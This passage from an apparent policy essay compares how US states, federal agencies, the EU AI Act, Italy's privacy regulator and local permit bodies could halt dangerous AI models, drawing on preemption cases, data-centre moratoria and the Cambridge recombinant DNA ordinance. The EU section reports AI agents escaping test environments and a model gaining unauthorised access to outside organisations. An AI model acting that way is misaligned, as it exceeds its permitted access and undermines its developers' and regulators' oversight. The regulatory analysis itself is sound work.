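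The company's remaining argument is implied preemption. The company can obey both governments, because the Secretary allowed but did not require it to offer the function. It would therefore have to show that Ohio's order obstructs what Congress wanted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a state lawsuit over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court allowed a suit over a boat without a propeller guard, although the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it.

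Ohio's case looks more like the second. By rescinding the order, the Secretary found only that the model no longer threatened mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, not that it was safe. A disabled pumping station can be a serious nuisance well below those thresholds.

A federal licence would give the company a better argument, but only if Congress wrote the law to displace state requirements. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though the FDA had approved the label. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked a suit over an approved heart catheter because the statute on medical devices expressly displaced differing state requirements. If the federal law set only minimum standards, Ohio could also argue that Congress had invited stricter state action.

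Ohio's weakest point is the reach of the order. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. But California was regulating sales within its own borders. An Ohio order that cut off code execution for Texans would be more vulnerable, and the judge could have limited it to users in Ohio. Companies can estimate a user's location from an internet address far more easily than they can check nationality, although criminals can disguise their location.

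The company would probably have to make all these arguments in Ohio's courts first. A state does not count as a "citizen" under the rule that lets defendants move lawsuits between citizens of different states into federal court, and a defence based on federal law is not enough to move a case either. An appeal could take months while the order stayed in force.

Congress could keep the states' safeguard and shorten that wait. It could let a state court restrict a model for users in that state for up to 14 days, and let the state's attorney general ask the Secretary for a national order in the meantime. The Secretary would have to answer in writing within 72 hours, and the state could challenge a refusal in the federal court in Washington. Ohio would get immediate protection, and a single court would decide whether users in other states should be protected too.

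## How the European Union divides the power

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and was amended in July 2026, is the most developed enacted scheme for dividing the power to halt AI between levels of government. For the most capable models, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can use the Act's halting power. A national authority can halt many AI products in its own country, and the other 26 countries then follow or object. American law has no such procedure for deciding whether the rest of the country should follow an Ohio judge who halts a model.

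Which authority may act depends on whether the case concerns a *model* or a *system*. GPT-5.6 is a general-purpose model, while ChatGPT, a product that runs on such models, is a system.

### When one country acts first

Suppose a Dutch company sells a shopping app across Europe, and Spanish officials hear that its AI exploits elderly customers' confusion. The Act prohibits systems that exploit people's age in ways likely to cause serious harm. Spain's market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, can then use the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79*.

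The officials first evaluate whether the app complies with the Act. If it doesn't, they must order the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. They set the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days. They also inform the Commission and the other countries, because the problem extends beyond Spain, and the company must correct the app everywhere in the EU. If the company cooperates, one country's order can end the danger across the EU within three weeks.

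If the company does nothing, Spain must restrict or ban the app within Spain, without asking a judge first. EU product law normally gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before such a measure, but officials can skip this period in an emergency. Spain then notifies the Commission and the other EU countries, and must include the company's arguments. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the breach is a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take similar action.

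If somebody objects, the Commission reviews the ban under Article 81, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Commission consults Spain and the company, and must decide within six months of Spain's notification, or within 60 days if the ban concerns a prohibited practice. If it upholds the ban, every EU country must restrict the app. Otherwise, Spain must lift the ban.

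The table assumes that Spain allows the full 15 working days and notifies the others on the day it imposes the ban.

| Event | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Spain orders the company to correct the app | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| The deadline passes, and Spain bans the app in Spain | Day 21 | Day 21 |
| Time for objections runs out | About day 112 | Day 51 |
| The Commission's deadline, if somebody objected | About day 204 | Day 81 |

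The ban protects Spanish customers from day 21, even if other countries object. Portuguese customers might have to wait until day 81, or day 204 for an ordinary breach. Treating silence as agreement makes sense because few authorities have the staff to repeat each other's investigations, but it also means that a mistaken ban could spread across Europe without any other authority reviewing it.

The main weakness of Article 79 for dealing with dangerous AI is that danger is enough to start an evaluation, but authorities can issue an order only if the system breaches the Act. Article 82 lets them act against a dangerous system that complies with the Act, but only if it is "high-risk", a legal category for uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules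 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, national authorities can use Article 79 mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of transparency duties, such as failing to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

The San Francisco company whose model the criminals used against water utilities has probably done neither. Even a Spanish official who was certain that its chatbot was helping the attackers would have no grounds for an order under Article 79.

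### The Commission's powers over models

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in US bills. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

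If the Commission suspected that the San Francisco company's model was dangerous, it could first demand documents and information under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act. If the answers were insufficient, the AI Office could evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* also lets the office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member countries. It can then hire outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

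Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". It may also request safeguards against a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 attaches no such condition to withdrawal, so on a literal reading the Commission needs less evidence for the harsher measure. A developer would surely argue that withdrawing a model cannot be "necessary and appropriate" before anyone has evaluated it.

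Article 93 does not require a threat of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the Commission could act much earlier than a US official could under the FRONTIER Act or AEGIS. But it sets no deadlines and has no separate emergency procedure. It also sets no expiry date for a withdrawal, which could leave a developer worse off than under the FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders.

A developer that refuses a request about a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. However, the Act has no daily penalty for refusing, so a developer that expected to earn more than the fine might keep the model running and fight the case in the EU's courts.

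These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Developers replace their leading models so often that this extra year probably exempts few of the most dangerous ones.

### Requests for information so far

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned the security, outside testing and monitoring of advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

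The Hugging Face break-in led to more pointed questions from the AI Office. OpenAI had already given the office documents voluntarily, as had Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

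On 6 November the office asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission has a broad power to halt models, but it will use that power late if it first learns of a danger from the press.

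It may also lack authority over these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers both companies' tests. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so the lawyers' argument is stronger for OpenAI's unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, if Sol was already available in Europe. The official's reading is sensible policy for the unreleased model, but it stretches the Act's wording. Legislators could settle the matter by limiting the exemption to tests that stay contained.

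Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Its sources also described a theory that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 93 to restrict or withdraw any model.

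### How the Omnibus moved cases to Brussels

The original Act gave the AI Office a non-exclusive power to supervise a chatbot if the same company had made both the chatbot and the model behind it. The Omnibus made that power exclusive and extended it to chatbots and models from different companies in the same group. It also gave the office sole charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the Omnibus's publication to 24 July and its entry into force to three days later.

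The AI Office now supervises ChatGPT, while a German authority would supervise a Munich start-up's hiring tool that runs on OpenAI's model. National authorities also still supervise AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, some AI used by police, border officials and banks, and AI used in the courts. They supervise most organisations that only use an AI system, too, so a German authority could act against a Hamburg employer that used ChatGPT unlawfully.

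The AI Office must notify the national authority before banning a system in that country, but does not need its consent. If Spanish officials suspect that ChatGPT breaks the AI Act, they must send the AI Office a reasoned request. The office then has up to four months to tell them whether it intends to use its powers, and any investigation would come after that.

The AI Office can inspect business premises, seal records and order a company to explain its system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily revenue, or nearly $7 million a day for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. The daily penalties apply to AI systems, such as chatbots, but not to the models underlying them, so the Office has less power to make a company comply when the danger comes from the model.

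Before finding that a system breaks the Act, the office must send the company preliminary findings and explain what it is considering. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether the office could withdraw a dangerous system before that. Its explanatory text lets the office rely on the withdrawal powers in general product law, which suggests that it could, but the law should state such an emergency power explicitly.

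The official case for the shift is that it makes supervision more coherent and effective. The AI Office already examines the model, so it can use the same evidence for the chatbot, and the company doesn't have to answer separate questions from 27 countries. Several countries were also late in setting up their authorities, and a small country may never employ many people who can judge a frontier model.

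Brussels also has few people working on AI safety. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that fewer than a third of the office's staff worked on AI safety. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU budget.

The stronger objection is political, because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a commissioner who feared tariffs might hesitate to halt an American chatbot. Under the old rules, a national authority might have acted instead. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement. The American dispute over preemption also involves the worry that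 a single decision-maker might hesitate.

### The same argument inside Germany

Germany's 16 regional states, the Länder, carry out most federal laws and do much of the country's product inspection. In February 2026, the federal cabinet approved a bill that would make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, the main market surveillance authority for AI. The financial regulator would supervise AI in banking. Existing inspectors, many of them regional, would remain responsible for AI in the products they already check.

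Supervision of the Länder's own use of AI, especially by their police, was more contentious. The AI Act requires independent supervision of AI in policing, border control and the courts, and names data-protection authorities as one option. The federal government preferred an independent chamber within the network agency. Regional data-protection commissioners objected that a federal body would then supervise regional authorities, a task the German constitution largely leaves to the Länder. They also argued that they already had the necessary independence.

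The German government made the practical argument that AI specialists are scarce, so one agency should employ them instead of 16 regional offices competing for them. This is persuasive for commercial products, since an AI hiring tool has the same faults in Hamburg as in Munich. It is less persuasive for police work, because someone who believes that Bavaria's police misuse an AI system has good reason to want a nearby supervisor who knows the force. The federal agency could test the technology for everyone and let regional supervisors decide on its use by regional police.

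Neither level of government in Germany could halt a frontier model under the AI Act, because that power belongs to the European Commission. Germany's dispute is therefore mainly about who supervises products and their users.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, halted ChatGPT in 2023 without relying on an AI law. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets authorities ban data processing temporarily or permanently.

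Ten days before the order, a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the model, and objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgency rule, without a judge's approval. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI explained how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The outage lasted about nine days longer than the public went without Fable 5 in June 2026, but OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, was given a published list of what it needed to change.

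The block was also easy to get round. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools that evade such blocks.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Those rulings concerned the fine, so they did not decide whether a regulator may shut down a chatbot overnight. As with the Fable 5 order, service returned before any court had ruled on that question.

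The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On 28 January 2025 it gave the companies behind the chatbot 20 days to explain what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante rejected that answer and ordered an immediate halt on 30 January. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them at home.

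In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, a regional official, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. EU law requires platforms to examine such reports but allows them to disagree.

The Omnibus leaves these privacy powers intact, but repeating the 2023 order against OpenAI would be harder. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so each country's authority could act alone. It has since made an Irish company responsible for European users' data, and Ireland's authority now leads on its cases. Privacy law is also poorly suited to many dangers, since the San Francisco company could handle personal data properly while its model helped criminals attack a reservoir.

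### Grok and the Digital Services Act

The Commission's handling of Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows how this division works when the system is part of a large platform. People used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, which spread on the social network X. In mid-January 2026, xAI said it had stopped Grok's account on X from depicting real people in revealing clothing, and had blocked users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January (Foo and Tabahriti, 2026, *EU launches investigation into Musk’s Grok over explicit AI images*).

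The Commission acted under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives it the lead role in regulating very large online platforms. It involved Ireland's media regulator because X has its European base there. According to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*, the Commission was examining whether X had assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform, and could impose interim measures. But the company had announced its own restrictions before the investigation began. An earlier case against X, opened in December 2023, took two years to produce a €120 million fine.

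The EU has since banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The prohibitions, announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems made for that purpose, and systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office enforces these rules against Grok. If Irish officials found that the safeguards had failed, their only option under the AI Act would be to ask the Commission to act, and they might wait four months for a decision.

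### A faster route in privacy law

The EU coordinates well. One national order can lead to corrections in 27 countries, a second body can correct a mistaken ban, and a model's developer deals with a single regulator. But the Commission holds most of the power to act in the cases where hours could matter most. It could act quickly, and four months is only the maximum wait for a reply. Until it does act, though, a national official who sees the danger first has no power under the AI Act to protect people.

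Privacy law handles the same problem better. The GDPR lets a national authority impose an urgent ban within its own territory for up to three months, even when another country's authority is the company's lead regulator. The national authority can then ask a board of Europe's data-protection authorities for an urgent decision, due within two weeks.

Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used this route against Meta. In July 2023 its authority temporarily banned the company from using Norwegians' personal data for certain targeted advertising. The board extended the ban across the European Economic Area at the end of October. The extension took three and a half months, but Norwegians had some protection in the meantime.

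The AI Act should have a similar rule, and the time limits that would suit American states would work here too. A national authority could restrict a chatbot or a hosted model in its own country for up to 14 days, and the AI Office would have 72 hours to extend, replace or lift the order. A mistaken order would affect one country for a few days. OpenAI's block in Italy shows that a company can carry out a national halt within about a day without switching its product off everywhere else.

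## The case for local permits

Most cities and counties deal with AI when someone applies to build something, usually a data centre. Local officials can refuse the application before anything runs there, without having to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Supporters of local control want to protect that power from state and federal governments. Some also hope to use it against dangerous AI, as well as against noise and high electricity bills.

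### Why residents might decide better

People who live beside a hazardous site bear most of the risk and may get little of the benefit. They also know local conditions. When residents of East Fishkill, New York, learned of a plan for a one-gigawatt data centre, a local farm owner said his aquifer had run dry in past years and he had needed to truck in water, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan, says not a 'single tax* (2026). An official in Albany could easily miss such a history of water shortages. The town board passed a three-year moratorium in June, a month before the state acted.

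Local officials can also bargain. St. Louis obtained about $15 million for digital access, transport and environmental projects in exchange for supporting a data centre, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*.

A local veto is most valuable when the central authority is slow or too friendly to the industry. In September 2026 Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, paused state approvals of data centres, but an automated permit system kept running for another month, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026). After Abbott lost the November election, the state's environmental agency resumed issuing permits on a directive from his office, although his successor had promised her own moratorium from January. A town with the power to refuse data centres itself would not have depended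 on the governor's timing.

Local governments can be captured too, and perhaps more easily, because one project may transform a small town's tax revenue. Aurora, Colorado, was prepared to give a data centre up to $39 million in tax rebates. After the project was withdrawn, the city's mayor welcomed the end of a "nightmare".

### What a permit covers

Cities and counties mostly control land use, building safety, noise, traffic and sometimes the water supply. State agencies usually handle air pollution and electricity rates. An advisory commission in Fort Worth, Texas, gave the city 19 recommendations, including closed-loop cooling to save water, zoning standards to protect homes, and a study of low-frequency noise (CBS News, *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*). Rules like these can make a data centre much easier to live near, but they don't affect what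 a model does.

A local authority has only the powers its state gives it, and the power to zone concerns the use of land, so it may not cover conditions about the model, such as a safety test before anyone runs it on the site. The Supreme Court also limits what officials can demand in return for a permit. Under *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) and *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a demand for land must be connected to the project's expected impact and roughly proportional to it, and the Court has since extended the rule to demands for money. A county could probably make a developer pay for a new water main, but it would struggle to charge the developer for testing whether a model can design a pathogen.

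The permit holder may not know which models run in the building. In Trenton, Ohio, the developer is Prologis, a property company, and the likely tenant is Amazon's cloud business, whose customers run their own software. A permit condition on the building's owner would have to bind its tenant's customers.

Permits work much better when an AI system acts through something physical in one place, such as a robotaxi or an automated biology laboratory.

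### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

The best precedent for local control is a biology dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard planned to renovate a laboratory for work that included recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some of its biologists thought this was too dangerous for a crowded city. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked Harvard and warned that something "could crawl out of the laboratory", according to a retrospective in Cambridge Day.

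The council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day the National Institutes of Health (NIH) released national safety guidelines. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 (the most secure) and graded host microbes by how unlikely they were to survive outside the lab. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that year. Less hazardous work could continue. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

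The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. His letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) explains his choice of members. He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time lobbying the neutral members. He rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute had started among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He chose residents from different parts of the city, with the health commissioner as chair. They included a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a nun from a Catholic hospital and a public health nurse. None had done biological research, but one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, so the board knew more about the subject than its reputation suggests.

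Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research in Cambridge would harm public health. Its members could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and reports from their biohazard committees. They met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides, much as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the debate, both praised the board's work.

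The council adopted the recommendations by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) took most of its technical content from the NIH, including future amendments. The main local additions were that:

- each institution had to write a safety manual, train its staff and include a community representative on its biohazards committee;
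- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened host microbes;
- laboratories had to test those microbes for purity and resistance to antibiotics, and try to detect whether any had survived in workers' bodies;
- institutions had to investigate unusual illnesses among workers and report them to the city.

The ordinance banned anything more hazardous than P3 work with weakened microbes. A new city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility. If the NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, the city committee still had to approve it. The ordinance applied to all such experiments in Cambridge, whereas the NIH could impose its guidelines only on institutions it funded.

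DNA research continued in Cambridge. Harvard went on building its laboratories, and in 1980 the council revived the board to study commercial manufacture, according to McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*. Cambridge then regulated companies more strictly than it had regulated universities. Biogen, a genetic engineering company, opened there in 1983, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, says the established oversight helped attract companies. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and being near Harvard and MIT surely mattered more, but local rules clearly did not drive the industry away. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws on DNA research.

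Cambridge could enforce its rules because the microbes, the workers and the neighbours were all within its borders. It could also borrow the NIH's containment levels instead of inventing its own. A city that wanted to grade frontier models today would have no similar federal scale to copy. Cambridge's permits may still matter for AI. If a model designed experiments for an automated laboratory in the city, the company running the laboratory would presumably need a permit, just as it would for experiments designed by a person.

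### How nuclear law divides safety from land use

Congress did the opposite with nuclear power. It gave a federal agency control of reactor safety and let the states decide whether they wanted reactors.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *PG&E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). California had barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a demonstrated way to dispose permanently of their most radioactive waste. The Court rejected two utilities' argument that federal law displaced the ban. It held that the federal government had complete control of nuclear safety, but that states kept their traditional authority over the need for more power, the type of plant, land use and electricity prices. The Court accepted California's explanation that the ban's purpose was economic, since unsolved waste disposal could make plants expensive and unreliable.

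The ban did not conflict with the federal decision to keep licensing reactors because, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted, that decision could not force a utility to build one. A federal finding that a plant is safe therefore does not require a state to allow it.

The Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* describes the resulting test, under which federal law displaces a state law if the state acted out of concern about radiation, or if the law has a "direct and substantial" effect on safety decisions in building and running plants. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that would have let the state close a reactor, because it concluded that legislators' real concern was radiation. Injured people can still sue under state law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal control of safety did not rule out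 damages for radiation injuries, even punitive ones.

Congress could divide authority over AI in the same way. A federal regulator would decide whether a model was safe to run, while states and their local authorities would decide whether to accept a data centre. Courts would uphold a county's refusal if it was based on the risk of exhausting the water supply, but not if it was based on the risk that the tenant's next model might escape. Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 already move towards this division by limiting what cities can require of AI developers.

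However, the analogy fails because a model can harm people from a data centre anywhere. A reactor can contaminate the county that hosts it, so residents who reject one on economic grounds are also safer from radiation. Rejecting a data centre doesn't give them similar protection from the model.

The division of authority over nuclear power also depends on a working federal regulator. No reactor can operate without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can also shut reactors down. If Congress took authority over AI safety away from cities and states before it created an equivalent regulator for AI, nobody would have the power to shut down a dangerous system.

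A further difficulty is that a council might vote against a data centre because its members fear AI, but give water use as the reason. The CBS News exit poll from the 2026 midterms found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose data centres in their communities, while those who expect AI to help society are more open to them. Judges would have to either investigate what councillors really thought, as in the Vermont case, or accept their stated reason, as in the California one. Accepting a stated reason backed by evidence seems better, because a water shortage is a real problem even if the councillors also fear superintelligence.

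### The data-centre pauses of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban on new data centres, one of the first by an American city. Local authorities imposed more than 300 temporary or permanent bans between 2023 and the end of June 2026, the vast majority of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). A National League of Cities tracker, which its compilers call incomplete, listed at least 76 local governments that had tried to impose a ban. Only three of them, including St. Charles, had adopted permanent bans. Most of the others wanted time to write rules.

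On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026).

New York has the first statewide pause. In June its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres that would draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, but on 14 July she issued a narrower executive order, which stops discretionary environmental permits for centres of 50 megawatts or more for a year while officials study the effects on electricity, water and air (Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*). The state had 30 applications pending. A trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI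 prefers her order to the bill (WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, 2026). In early December the bill had still not reached her (Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026). Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

Other states may follow. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large data centres on her first day in office, and legislators there are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months (KRWG, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it.

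Local pauses have proved weakest against projects that already had approval. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, amended the city charter in November to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, with about 80% in favour. Prologis, which was building a 250-megawatt data centre there, sued nine days after the vote. It had received a zoning certificate in December 2025 and had spent more than $42 million. It argues that state law gives it *vested rights*, meaning that later rules cannot take away a permission the developer has already relied on. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data centre under the old zoning rules because the developers had applied before the city changed them.

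Protecting vested rights is fair to builders, who need to know the rules before they spend money. But it makes permits a poor tool against dangers that officials discover late.

### When a state overrides a local refusal

West Virginia has gone furthest in taking this power away. The West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* bars cities and counties from enforcing any rule that limits "in any way" the building or operation of a data centre that the state has certified as "high impact". Certified centres are exempt from local zoning, noise and lighting rules, building permits, inspections and licences, but they still pay local taxes and must follow the state building code. Conservation West Virginia, an advocacy group, complains that Tucker County residents who oppose a proposed complex that could cover 10,000 acres therefore cannot get their county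 to block it.

Texas gives its counties little power. Hill County adopted the first county moratorium in the state, and a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally cannot zone land. The commissioners rescinded the measure after two weeks, and the developer dropped its suit for $100,000 in legal fees. Hood County's commissioners rejected a moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Texas cities have more authority, and Denton's council unanimously approved a 90-day pause.

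In California, by contrast, a law that Governor Newsom signed in September requires environmental review of every data-centre project, even where local zoning would have allowed the project automatically (Mondaq's *California’s Governor Signs Nation’s “Most Comprehensive” Data Center Laws*).

A state can also override local support for a data centre. New York's pause applies even in towns that would welcome one, so the state is making the decision, even though the pause works through permits. Hochul has said that once the pause ends, companies should build only in communities that want them. That approach would preserve local consent better than either a statewide ban or West Virginia's law.

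### Whether the pauses restrain dangerous AI

Moratoria on construction leave existing data centres running. The measures described here set no conditions on models, so they affect dangerous AI only indirectly, through the supply of computing power.

A single refusal hardly changes that supply. East Fishkill's moratorium blocked a one-gigawatt project that could have been New York's largest data centre. Before Abbott's pause, the Texas grid operator was considering 474 gigawatts of projects. Developers will never build all of them, but the New York project was only about 0.2% the size of that total. Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, told Higgins that he expects data centres to "just move to the states with more favorable regulations" (*In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*).

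Aurora, Colorado, paused data centre applications for most of the city on 23 November but exempted undeveloped land to the east for future data centres. OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* reported that Microsoft had applied to build a data centre hours before the pause took effect.

Even if hundreds of permit refusals together made computing power scarce, a company might raise prices for ordinary customers before it cut back on training its next model. The shortage would affect hospitals and small firms first, and development of the most capable models, which worry people most, might be the last to slow down.

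Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed using a halt on construction as leverage instead. His bill, introduced in March, would stop new data centres from being built anywhere in the country until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Developers could not avoid the ban by moving to another county, though they could still build abroad. The ban would also give the industry a strong reason to want safety legislation soon, though it might favour a weak law.

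The one important exception to the relocation argument is a frontier training run, which may need tens of thousands of chips connected at one site, so the company could not quickly move it elsewhere. A county that closed such a site for a genuine safety breach could delay a new model by weeks or months. The delay would be accidental, however, since the fault would lie in the wiring or cooling and the inspectors would probably not know what the company was training.

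### Permits compared with central orders

The comparison below assumes a central authority with the emergency powers proposed in the FRONTIER Act.

| | Local permit | Central stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can prevent construction; slow to revoke after approval | Hours, once officials know of the danger |
| Expertise | Good on the site, water, noise and traffic; little on models | Better on models, if the agency has enough staff |
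| Reach | One site | Every user of a hosted model |
| Consent | Close to the residents affected, though not to people harmed elsewhere | Indirect, through national or state elections |
| Relocation | Easy for a hosted model; harder for a large training run | Difficult within the country; still possible abroad |

Local consent cannot cover risks to people who live elsewhere. In Cambridge, the residents who accepted the laboratory were the people it endangered. But a town that accepts a data centre in return for tax revenue cannot consent on behalf of an Ohio city whose water system the models inside might help someone attack. Residents should therefore be able to refuse the building, but their approval should not count as a judgement that the models are safe.

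Local inspectors could still help enforce a central order. Federal officials who halt a training run need to know whether the company has obeyed, and a city's building and fire inspectors are nearby and already know the site. A permit could require the operator to keep a tested way to cut power to each hall and to let inspectors confirm that the power is off. Firefighters would want such a shutoff anyway, and because the condition concerns building safety, it fits within ordinary local powers.

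## How California and its cities share power over robotaxis

Local officials cannot keep out a robotaxi that the state of California has approved, although they can sometimes block a data centre. This seems odd, because a robotaxi endangers only the people near it, most of whom live in or visit the city. San Francisco has complained about driverless cars since 2022, but only the state has had the power to halt them. The state took the whole driverless fleet of Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary, off the road in October 2023 and barred Waymo, Google's sister company, from freeways in November 2026.

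### Who controls what

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls but does not license robotaxi services. A recall of a self-driving car usually means the company installs new software, and the cars may keep driving in the meantime.

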